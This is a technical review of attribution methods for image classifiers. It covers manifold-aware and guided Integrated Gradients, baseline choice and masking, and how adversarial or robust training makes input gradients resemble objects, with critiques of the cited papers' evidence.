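Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline image to the input photograph. With a black baseline, the image a tenth of the way along is the photograph at a tenth of its brightness, so a pixel value of 200 becomes 20. Few training photographs are almost black. Still, a dimmed photograph is less strange than the average of two photographs, which looks like a double exposure.

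Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, plot a classifier's response along this path for a photograph of a dog. The response rises rapidly at the start, because even a dim photograph shows the dog's features, and then levels off. They attribute much of the noise in the map to the long flat stretch. To see how a flat stretch can add noise, consider how fast the class score changes along the line:

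$$\frac{dS_c}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Where the score is flat along the path, the sum of the pixels' terms is close to zero, but individual terms can be large and cancel. If one pixel's term is +3 and another's is −3 over the last 80 per cent of the path, the map adds 2.4 to the first pixel and subtracts 2.4 from the second, even though the score hasn't changed. Checking completeness doesn't detect this error, because the total is still correct.

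Any smooth path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the photograph can replace the straight line:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

The values $A_i$ add up to the same total on every path, but the path can change each pixel's share. For example, if the output is the product of two pixel values that both rise from 0 to 1, each pixel gets 0.5 on the straight line. If the first pixel reaches 1 before the second starts to rise, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. The path makes no difference for a classifier that is a weighted sum, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

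Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that gives equal scores to interchangeable pixels for every possible classifier, so a method that uses another path loses this guarantee.

### Low-gradient pixels first

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues proposed Guided Integrated Gradients in 2021 to avoid steep parts of the classifier's output. At each step, the method computes the gradient at the current image and moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values. It leaves pixels with large gradients for later steps, when their gradients may have shrunk.

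Moving some pixels while freezing others can produce patchy images. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the geometry of the manifold. In photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together along edges and textures, so a realistic change seldom involves only a few separate pixels.

On the circle, lowering only the first value of the realistic image (0.71, 0.71) by 0.1 gives an image 0.07 inside the circle. Kim and colleagues' off-manifold drift proposition covers such steps. It uses the manifold's reach $\tau$, the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. For the unit circle, $\tau = 1$. Between two points on the manifold a distance $s$ apart, the manifold can bend away from the tangent space by at most $s^2/(2\tau)$, so a step of length $s$ leaves the manifold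 if its component at right angles to the tangent space is larger than that. The proposition requires a component above $s^2/\tau$ and an $s$ of at most $\tau/2$. In the example, $s$ is 0.1 and $s^2/\tau$ is 0.01, so the component of 0.07 is large enough.

The proposition is correct, but it assumes that the step starts on the manifold and that the component at right angles to it is large, so it does not cover a whole path from a black image. Kim and colleagues also add up the components to bound the distance from the manifold at the end of the path. This is only an upper bound, and the path ends at the photograph itself, where the distance is zero. Measurements are needed to determine whether the intermediate images are far from realistic.

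### Paths through a decoder

Zaher and colleagues keep the path realistic with a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder trained so that random codes (the lists of numbers given to the decoder) also produce plausible images. If a code $z$ changes by a small amount $dz$, the image changes by $J\,dz$, where $J$ contains the derivative of every pixel value with respect to every number in the code. The squared size of the change is

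$$\lVert J\,dz\rVert^2 = dz^\top J^\top J\,dz$$

so the matrix $J^\top J$ acts as a ruler, or metric, for the space of codes. It measures a step by how much the image changes. A geodesic is the shortest path by this ruler. Manifold Integrated Gradients finds an approximate geodesic from the baseline's code to the photograph's code, decodes the codes along it into images, and sums the classifier's gradients over those images.

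The decoder $g(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$ turns a single number, the code, into a point on the circle. A straight line from code 0 to code $\pi/2$ decodes to the quarter circle between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the images stay realistic without a search for a geodesic. The metric matters when codes have several numbers and many routes are possible. Enhanced Integrated Gradients, an earlier method, uses the straight line between codes.

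Zaher and colleagues trained their autoencoders on photographs of pets and flowers. The autoencoders could not reproduce plain black or white images, so the researchers added such images to the training data. This puts the baseline on the learned manifold, even though it does not show a pet or a flower. They then passed the whole dataset through the autoencoder and trained the classifiers on the reconstructions.

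Infidelity is the average squared error when a map is used to predict how a change to the image will change the output. On images of pets, it was 1.86 for Manifold Integrated Gradients, 7.65 for Integrated Gradients and 4.30 for an average of Integrated Gradients over noisy copies. The largest change in a map after a small change to the image fell from 0.87 to 0.17. Results for images of flowers were similar.

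Zaher and colleagues also altered images so that the Integrated Gradients map would imitate the map of a different image. With a ResNet-18 on pet images, the Manifold Integrated Gradients maps kept a structural similarity of 0.91 to the originals, compared with 0.48 for Integrated Gradients. However, the attack was designed against Integrated Gradients, and the researchers note that an attacker who targeted the new method might do better.

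The claim that the maps are closer to human perception rests on example pictures. The classifiers are also unusual, because their final training used only images that the decoder could produce. If the decoder blurs a cat's fur, the classifier is likely to rely less on fine fur texture than one trained on the original photographs. Applying the full procedure to an existing classifier would require retraining it, so the map would describe the retrained classifier, not the original.

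### Manifold-aligned guidance

Kim and colleagues combine the guided order with a decoder in Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients (MA-GIG), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They use the autoencoder of an existing image generator and explain classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Encode the black baseline and the photograph as codes.
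2. Decode the current code into an image, and compute how much the class probability would change with each number in the code.
3. Select the 5 per cent of numbers with the smallest effect and move them towards their values in the photograph's code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path has 200 steps.
5. Replace the two ends of the path with the real baseline and photograph. For each pixel, multiply the gradient by the pixel's change at each step, and add up the products.

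Changing one number in the autoencoder's code changes many pixels together. With a perfect autoencoder, every such small change would lie in the tangent space. Real autoencoders are imperfect, so Kim and colleagues claim only that the path tends to be more plausible.

They measured faithfulness with the insertion test and its reverse, deletion, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Their main measure, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score in the reported results. (The formula in the paper's appendix, taken literally, would compare two identical images.) These are results for a ResNet-18:

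| Method | DiffID, pets | DiffID, flowers | DiffID, ImageNet | Randomisation score, ImageNet | Seconds per image, pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.073 | 1.0 |
| Enhanced Integrated Gradients | 0.360 | 0.170 | 0.133 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.349 | 0.167 | 0.152 | −0.003 | 46.5 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.254 | 0.308 | 2.2 |
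| MA-GIG | 0.464 | 0.239 | 0.271 | 0.625 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets and three networks, and MA-GIG had the highest DiffID in eight of the nine combinations. Its gain over Guided Integrated Gradients on ImageNet is small, and it was still small (0.267 against 0.253) when they repeated the test with 5,000 photographs instead of 500. They also report that Grad-CAM and two methods that optimise masks directly have better insertion scores than MA-GIG on ImageNet.

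The two unguided decoder methods did poorly, which was less expected. Enhanced Integrated Gradients scored below plain Integrated Gradients in all nine cases, and Manifold Integrated Gradients in eight. A path through decoded images therefore did not make the maps more faithful by this measure. The comparison may be unfair to Manifold Integrated Gradients, since Kim and colleagues ran only two rounds of its search for a geodesic and did not retrain the classifiers on reconstructions. However, most people want to explain existing classifiers rather than retrained ones.

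Kim and colleagues also tested how realistic the path was, counting an intermediate image as supported if its features in the classifier were close enough to those of real photographs. About 57 per cent of images on the MA-GIG path were supported, compared with 40 per cent for Guided Integrated Gradients. MA-GIG's intermediate images were also closer to the final photograph on a standard measure of perceptual distance, but this does not measure realism. The ResNet-18's average confidence in the correct class along the path was only 5 per cent for MA-GIG and 3 per cent for Guided Integrated Gradients, so the classifier did not recognise the object for most of either path.

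### What a realistic path cannot remove

A realistic path avoids strange images, but the classifier can still be sensitive in off-manifold directions at every realistic image on the path. The circle shows the consequence. Take two classifiers:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_2, \qquad h(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + 5\,(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2)$$

On the circle the term in brackets is zero, so $f$ and $h$ give every realistic image the same score. Along the circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), however, the map is (0, 1) for $f$ but (5, −4) for $h$. The unwanted part of $h$'s gradient is always at right angles to the path, so it adds nothing to the total. But a path method adds up each pixel's contributions separately, and the unwanted parts do not cancel for single pixels. The straight line also gives (5, −4) for $h$, so the realistic path brings no improvement here.

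The route around the circle would help if $h$ behaved strangely only well inside the circle, for example near (0.5, 0.5), because the route never goes there. Decoder paths can therefore remove noise that comes from visiting unrealistic images, but not noise from off-manifold sensitivity at realistic ones. Zaher and colleagues describe their map as an accumulation of perceptually aligned gradients, which is accurate only if the classifier's gradients are already aligned at the images on the path.

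Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space at each step would make the maps for $f$ and $h$ identical, at (1/3, 2/3). But because the two pixel values always change together on the circle, the first pixel would get a third of the credit even for $f$, which does not depend on that pixel.

### Paths defined by the classifier

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also use geodesics, but their metric comes from the classifier instead of a decoder and does not keep the images along the path realistic. The length of a path is the total rise and fall of the class score along it, so the shortest paths are those on which the score climbs steadily.

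Finding such a path for a photograph is difficult, so their program starts with the straight line and shifts its points away from steep gradients, with a penalty for moving them far. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the resulting paths are heuristic approximations of geodesics. They explained a ConvNeXt network's decisions on 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC and measured how far the class probability fell when they masked the highest-scoring pixels. Averaged over different amounts of masking, their method's score was 0.27, compared with 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for a random ranking. Each map took about 14 minutes, while Integrated Gradients took about a second.

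In one example photograph, black fighter jets are missing from the Integrated Gradients map because the baseline is also black. On a path that isn't straight, a black pixel can brighten and then darken again, so it can get a nonzero score.

Salek and Enguehard also propose that the absolute scores in a map should add up to the absolute change in the output, which would rule out cancellation like that on the flat stretch. Their theorem that a path meets this condition exactly when it is a geodesic of their metric fails in a simple case. When the output is $x_1 - x_2$, every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives the scores 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by 1. The straight line is a shortest path here, so it should meet the condition, but it doesn't. The condition is also a questionable goal, since some pixels do count against a class.

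FRInGe, or Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), starts from the photograph and aims for a prediction that gives every class the same probability, so it does not need a baseline image. It takes the shortest path from the classifier's prediction for the photograph to this uniform prediction in Fisher–Rao geometry, a standard way to measure distance between probability distributions. The probabilities add up to one, so their square roots form a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the shortest path is an arc of a great circle. FRInGe then changes the photograph in small steps so that the classifier's predictions roughly follow this arc, and adds up the gradients along the way.

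The program might make the prediction uniform by adding a faint speckle that nobody would notice, leaving an image that doesn't look blank, so Martino and Tschiatschek add penalties that favour smooth images and smooth changes. On six ImageNet networks, they checked whether each pixel's share of the map matched its share of the change in confidence. In the version of this test that inserts pixels, FRInGe had the best average among the external methods on five networks, scoring 0.761 on Inception-v3 compared with 0.673 for Integrated Gradients. Without the smoothness penalties, its results were worse on all six. At least part of the improvement therefore comes from a preference for smooth pictures, which gives no information about what the classifier uses.

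### Choosing the baseline

Every path method except FRInGe starts from a baseline, which defines what it means for a pixel to be missing. Researchers have used black, white, blurred and noisy images as baselines. Expected Gradients averages the maps from many baselines, typically real images from the dataset. This avoids choosing an arbitrary colour, but the images along a straight line between two photographs are blends of both, like double exposures.

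*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different baseline for each photograph. The method relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The researchers train a flow, a network that gradually turns random noise into realistic images, and run it backwards from the photograph to find a matching noise image. They then run the flow forward from that noise image and add up the classifier's gradients along the way. The intermediate images are partly noise, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that these images are realistic.

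In the ideal case, each photograph's path is a straight line, so the method becomes Integrated Gradients with a well-chosen baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared the learned path with a straight line between the same two images on a subset of CIFAR-10. The learned path did slightly better on insertion and slightly worse on deletion, so bending the path brought no clear benefit in this test once the baseline was fixed.

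Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, choose the baseline to maximize the fraction of the map that lies in the tangent space. That fraction therefore can't serve as independent evidence that the map is good.

For a weighted sum with no zero weights and unrestricted pixel values, one can produce any map by choosing the right baseline. For example, with the earlier weights (9, 1, 2) and image (0, 0.5, 1), a black baseline gave the map (0, 0.5, 2), but the baseline (0, 0, 0.5) gives (0, 0.5, 1), which is identical to the image. Choosing a baseline for how the map looks can therefore make the map resemble the object without making it more informative about the classifier.

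### Blanked and refilled regions

Masking methods create more obviously unrealistic images. If occlusion covers a dog's head with a grey square and the class score falls, the cause may be the missing head or the square itself, since no training photograph shows a dog with its head covered this way.

Insertion and deletion tests also use unrealistic images, so the evidence that realistic paths give more faithful maps comes largely from such images. Kim and colleagues replaced removed pixels with an average value. Martino and Tschiatschek blurred them, and Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path consists of blurred images, had the best insertion and deletion scores. Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that the method had an advantage because the tests also used blurring.

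Shapley values, which come from game theory as a way to divide a payoff among players, also depend on masks. An image region's Shapley value is the average change in the class score when the region is revealed, over all the orders in which the regions could appear. Computing it requires scoring images in which some regions are still hidden. Zhang and colleagues point out that each way of hiding regions gives a different explanation, and that many of the resulting images look unnatural.

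In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) define this score without unrealistic images. If $S$ is the set of visible regions, the score is the average output over realistic images $X$ that agree with the photograph $x$ in those regions:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, which are either both 1 or both −1, equally often. The classifiers $x_1$ and $5x_2 - 4x_1$ then agree on every real image. For the image (1, 1), setting hidden pixels to 0 gives Shapley values of (1, 0) for the first classifier and (−4, 5) for the second. With the on-manifold score, both classifiers get (0.5, 0.5), because seeing either pixel reveals the other. The second classifier's map no longer shows its large, opposing weights, but the first classifier's map now credits a pixel that the classifier ignores. On-manifold values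 therefore describe how informative a region is about the output, not which pixels the classifier uses.

Generative infilling makes the idea practical for photographs. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) use a generative model to fill a hidden region with plausible content based on the rest of the picture. They then search for the regions whose replacement most changes the classifier's decision. If the hidden region covers a bird on a branch, the model might fill it with more branch and sky, so the classifier receives a picture that could be real.

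Filling in the masked region can also hide the effect a researcher wants to measure. If only the dog's head is missing, the model that fills the gap may use the body to draw another head. The class score will then barely fall, even if the classifier relies heavily on heads.

FUD, a method for evaluating saliency maps from the 2026 ICLR conference, avoids querying the classifier on blanked images by using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. This addresses the objection to grey squares, but the result depends on the diffusion model as well as the classifier. The test could also favour maps made with a similar generative model, because both would use the same standard for what a realistic image looks like.

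### Whether the structure comes from the generative model

The main objection to decoder paths is that the structure in a clean map may come from the generative model rather than the classifier. Decoded images contain outlines and fur regardless of what the classifier has learned, and the map is the product of the classifier's gradients and the changes in those images.

Part of this concern applies equally to plain Integrated Gradients. If the gradient were constant along the path, the map would be that gradient multiplied by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, and the decoder would have no influence. With a black baseline, this is the same as Input × Gradient, which already copies some of the picture. Because the gradient does vary, the decoder influences the map by determining the images at which the gradient is evaluated.

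Kim and colleagues tested the objection with a version of the parameter-randomisation test, in which a higher score means that the maps respond more consistently when the network's weights become random. MA-GIG scored 0.625, far above the other methods in the table, so the decoder alone evidently does not produce its maps. But the score does not show whether a person could still see the dog in a random network's map. In MA-GIG the classifier also determines the order in which the code changes, so randomising the weights changes the path as well as the gradients. The near-zero score of Manifold Integrated Gradients is hard to attribute to its decoder, because Input × Gradient, which uses no decoder, scored −0.005.

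Other results show that the generative model does affect the maps. For the same ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues obtained DiffID scores from 0.233 to 0.264 with four autoencoders. The autoencoder with the smallest reconstruction error had the lowest score, below that of Guided Integrated Gradients, which uses no autoencoder. In the conference summary of *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, they advise careful validation before any high-stakes use because the method depends on the quality of the image generator. Zhang and colleagues compared maps from flows trained with three random seeds, so the differences between the maps came from the flows and not from the classifier. The rank correlation between the maps was 0.66 after one round of training and 0.88 after a second round that straightened the paths.

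Kim and colleagues give an encouraging example from the flower dataset, where watermarks often appear on pictures of certain species, such as sunflowers. The MA-GIG maps highlight these watermarks, which a map showing only the typical shape of a sunflower would not do. However, the decoder also has to reproduce the watermark, so its presence in the map doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. Removing the watermark from the photographs and measuring the change in the class score would show whether the classifier uses it.

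The evaluations of all five path methods from 2024 to 2026 used computed scores and example maps but no human judges, so claims that these maps are easier for people to understand are untested. A useful study would show people MA-GIG maps from a trained network and from a random one, without the photographs, and ask them to name the object. If they did equally well with both, the recognisable content of the maps would have come from the photograph and the decoder.

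## How training changes whether gradients resemble the object

A saliency method can average a classifier's gradients or add them up along a path, but training can change the gradients themselves. When a network has learned to withstand small changes to its input, a person can often make out the object in its plain input gradient. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. Alignment here mostly means that a map resembles the object, but in the part on object masks it means that the map matches the object's location.

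### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, like the panda that VGG-16 labelled "busby". Adversarial training teaches a network to label such images correctly. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

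The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The inner part finds the change $\delta$ to the image, within a size limit $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The usual way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and shrinks the total change back to the limit whenever it exceeds $\epsilon$. Training takes much longer because this search is run for every batch of images.

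Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use an artificial task to show that adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. In one version of the task, the label is +1 or −1, and a single strong feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time. Each of 100 weak features equals 0.3 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features predicts the label with more than 99 per cent accuracy. But an adversary who can shift every feature by 0.6 can turn the 0.3 into −0.3, and accuracy falls below 1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without this adversary. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on unaltered data in this task can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack.

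The averaging classifier's gradient is spread evenly over the weak features, while the robust classifier's gradient lies entirely on the strong feature. Both gradients are faithful, because the two classifiers use different features. A clear map from a robust network therefore does not explain an ordinary network trained on the same images.

### Gradients that look like the object

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of robust image classifiers and found that they were much closer to what people see in the picture than the gradients of ordinary classifiers. They explain that tiny changes to pixels don't affect people, so a network that is also unaffected should rely on features more like those that people use. Their evidence consisted of example pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, cautions that claims about the human alignment of robust models rest mostly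 on visualisations, and that settling them would take tests with human subjects.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by training it on images with random noise and averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of each new image. For an average of class scores, the gradient is

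$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_x S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad, so a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a smoothed score.

Kaur and colleagues judged alignment by following the gradient, changing an image step by step to raise the score of a target class. With an ordinary network, this generally produces a grainy version of the original image. Earlier work had found that with an adversarially trained network it produces an image resembling the target class, and Kaur and colleagues found the same with randomised smoothing. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) suggests a reason. It starts from the loss used in smoothing and derives an objective that aligns gradients.

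### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues explain these gradients with the data manifold. They start from two ratios, both of which are low for a well-behaved classifier. Relative off-manifold robustness compares how much the output $f$ changes under random noise $u$ with how much it changes when only the off-manifold part of that noise, $u_{\text{off}}$, is added:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

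On-manifold gradient alignment is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space:

$$\rho_2 = \frac{\lVert \nabla f(x) - \text{proj}_{\mathcal{T}_x}\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

Suppose an image has two pixel values, only the first can change realistically, and the gradient is (3, 1). The off-manifold part of the gradient is (0, 1), so $\rho_2 = 1/(9+1) = 0.1$. If we add independent noise $u_1$ and $u_2$ to the two pixels, each with a small variance $\sigma^2$, the output changes by $3u_1 + u_2$, whose average square is $9\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 10\sigma^2$. If only the second pixel gets noise, the average square is $\sigma^2$, so $\rho_1 = \sigma^2/(10\sigma^2) = 0.1$ as well.

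Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two ratios are equal when the noise is small enough for the output to change linearly. Larger noise could move an image to another part of a curved manifold, so the ratios may then differ. The theorem holds for every smooth classifier, robust or not. It shows that being insensitive to unrealistic changes is equivalent to having a gradient within the tangent space, but it does not explain why robust training should produce this property.

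The reason is not obvious, because the common robustness objectives penalise sensitivity equally in all directions. One of them, gradient norm regularisation, adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$ to the loss. Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that they acknowledge is not rigorous. The network still needs some sensitivity to realistic changes in order to label its training images, but it can lose the rest without labelling them any worse. For the earlier classifier $g(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$, where $x_2$ is always zero, the penalty is $26\lambda$. Setting the weight on $x_2$ to zero reduces the penalty to $\lambda$ and leaves every prediction unchanged, whereas reducing the weight on $x_1$ would weaken the predictions.

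The claim also has an exception in the artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues. The strong feature there is always exactly +1 or −1, so it cannot change slightly and stay realistic, and the tangent space contains only the weak features. The averaging classifier's gradient therefore lies entirely inside the tangent space ($\rho_2 = 0$), and the robust classifier's lies entirely outside it ($\rho_2 = 1$). The argument about the penalty depends on the network being able to do without off-manifold sensitivity, but here the robust classifier uses that sensitivity to distinguish two classes with a gap between them. Experiments are needed to determine whether photographs of different classes have such gaps.

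### Signal and distractor

A gradient in the tangent space can still highlight irrelevant objects, as it does on BlockMNIST. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a distractor, the pixels whose content is statistically independent of the label, and a signal, the smallest set of pixels that remains. If cats and dogs appear equally often against every kind of background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

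They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for someone who knows exactly how likely every image is in every class. If $p(x \mid i)$ is the probability density of image $x$ in class $i$, and all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class $i$ is

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

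The gradient of the log-density on the distractor pixels is the same vector $d$ for every class. The probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ add up to one, so the right-hand side is $d - d = 0$ on those pixels, and the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient lies entirely on the signal. From this, Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, meaning they describe realistic changes to the signal alone.

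Under the hypothesis, perceptual alignment depends on the dataset rather than on what people see. In the PASCAL VOC pictures, water helps to predict the label "boat", so it is part of the signal. The best classifier for that dataset would have a gradient partly on the water. This would count as perceptually aligned under the hypothesis, although most people would say that the map did not match the boat. Srinivas and colleagues note that a dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor, because even the background helps to predict the class. They expect gradients to be uninformative for such a dataset, since the whole picture is signal. ImageNet may well be one.

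### Three regimes of robustness

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and amounts of robust training. They estimated a tangent space of 128 dimensions for each photograph with an autoencoder. Then they changed the photographs at random, either within the tangent space or at right angles to it, and measured how far the outputs moved. The results fall into three regimes:

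| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Moderate | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Little changed | High | Resembles the object |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Resembles the object less |

Stronger robust training first reduced the networks' sensitivity to unrealistic changes, while sensitivity to realistic ones hardly moved. Past a certain point, sensitivity to realistic changes also fell, and accuracy fell with it. The pattern was similar for the different kinds of robust training, so it is probably not specific to adversarial training. It fits the argument about the penalty well, because the network loses the sensitivity it needs only when the robust training is strong.

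However, these curves do not directly show that the gradients lie in the tangent space. The experiment compares changes of the same total size, but 2,944 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are off-manifold. If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, the two curves would meet, but 96 per cent of the gradient's squared length would still be off-manifold. For half of the squared length to lie in the tangent space, the network would have to be 4.8 times as sensitive to a typical tangent direction as to a typical off-manifold one. A network can therefore be more robust off the manifold in this experiment and still have a large $\rho_2$.

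Srinivas and colleagues tested existing adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and found that the more robust networks had gradients more similar to a reference picture. They also trained excessively robust networks on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and both accuracy and similarity declined again.

Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A" at random above or below MNIST digits, so that the digit was the signal and the letter was the distractor. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared the effects on the output. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive still. The adversarially trained network's gradients also looked aligned with the digit.

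That result supports the idea that robust networks ignore distractors, but it does little to distinguish the signal manifold from the data manifold. The letter had the same shape in every image, so any noise on it was unrealistic as well as irrelevant. A distractor in varied handwriting would be a stricter test, because researchers could change it realistically and see whether the robust network still ignored the change.

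### What the similarity score measures

The last column of the table depends on a computed score. Srinivas and colleagues could not obtain the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, so they compared each network's gradient with the score of a diffusion model. The score, in this sense, is $\nabla \log p(x)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable most quickly. They get it from the model's denoiser $D$, which removes noise of size $\sigma$ from an image:

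$$\nabla \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

They then used LPIPS to measure how closely the gradient resembled the score. LPIPS compares the activations that two pictures produce in AlexNet, an older image classifier.

No person judged any of the maps. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of how similar two pictures are, but it was designed for photographs, not for gradients displayed as pictures. Srinivas and colleagues also chose the noise level $\sigma$ by how good the diffusion model's score looked. They did this before running the comparison, so they did not tune $\sigma$ to their result, but they did select a reference that looks like an object. A high similarity means that AlexNet's features for a gradient are close to its features for a particular picture from the diffusion model. The printed examples suggest that the gradient also looks more like the object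 to people.

The reference picture also differs from the theory in how it treats the background. The formula for the Bayes-optimal gradient subtracts everything the classes have in common, including the background, whereas the diffusion model's score subtracts nothing and so covers the background as well as the object. A gradient that correctly left the background blank could therefore be less similar to the reference picture.

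In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all ten class scores before softmax and compared the total with a diffusion model that had no class labels. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same function of the image to all ten scores can change their sum by any amount without changing any probability, so the summed gradient describes a quantity that has no effect on the classifier's decision. Srinivas and colleagues saw no qualitative difference when they repeated the comparison with the gradient for the predicted class and a diffusion model that uses class labels, so the finding does not depend on the odd choice of map.

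The gradient of a single class score has a milder form of the same weakness. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses robust classifiers to guide image generation, cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. It argues that a robust classifier resists this because the attack used in its training depends on the gradient. That is reasonable for the gradient of the loss, but the training does not protect the gradient of a raw class score, because adding the same function to every score can change that gradient without changing the loss or the attack.

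### How alignment changes during training

On MNIST32, where Bordt and colleagues could compute the tangent space exactly, adversarial training raised the fraction of the gradient in tangent space from 0.31 to 0.68. Measured by squared length, 54 per cent of the adversarially trained network's gradient was still off-manifold. But that network was on average about nine times as sensitive to a tangent direction as to an off-manifold one, compared with about three times for the ordinary network.

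Adversarial training also improved alignment on the other datasets. It took a lot of computation on MNIST32, where the program took 100 steps to find the adversarial images for each weight update.

Bordt and colleagues also tracked the fraction during training. It was no higher than chance before training, rose quickly in the first steps, and then declined as the ordinary network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoided the decline. So an ordinary network seems to learn the structure of the images early and later add sensitivity unrelated to realistic changes.

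In a further experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained the network on digits with random labels. Its gradients still became aligned with the data manifold to some degree. They conclude that a network learns some properties of the manifold from the images alone. A gradient that has some of the structure of a digit may therefore come from a network that has learned nothing general about which digit is which.

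### Training a network to have aligned gradients

If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{c}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x S_c(x),\ g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

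Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term, and $g(x,c)$ is a target for the gradient of class $c$. When the gradient points in the same direction as the target, the cosine is 1 and the new term is zero. Training uses no adversarial images.

Nobody knows the correct target for the gradient, so Ganz and colleagues tried several. The crudest was the difference between the current image and one arbitrary training image from each class. They also tried the class's average image, or its nearest image in the training set, in place of the arbitrary one. A more principled target used a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier's gradient is the score for images of class $c$ minus the score for images in general, so they took that difference from the diffusion model.

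The 2022 preprint *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* reports these accuracies on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5.

| Training | ResNet-18: unaltered images | ResNet-18: under attack | Vision transformer: unaltered images | Vision transformer: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| Gradient target from one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 78.1% | 15.5% |
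| Gradient target from diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% | 72.8% | 43.0% |

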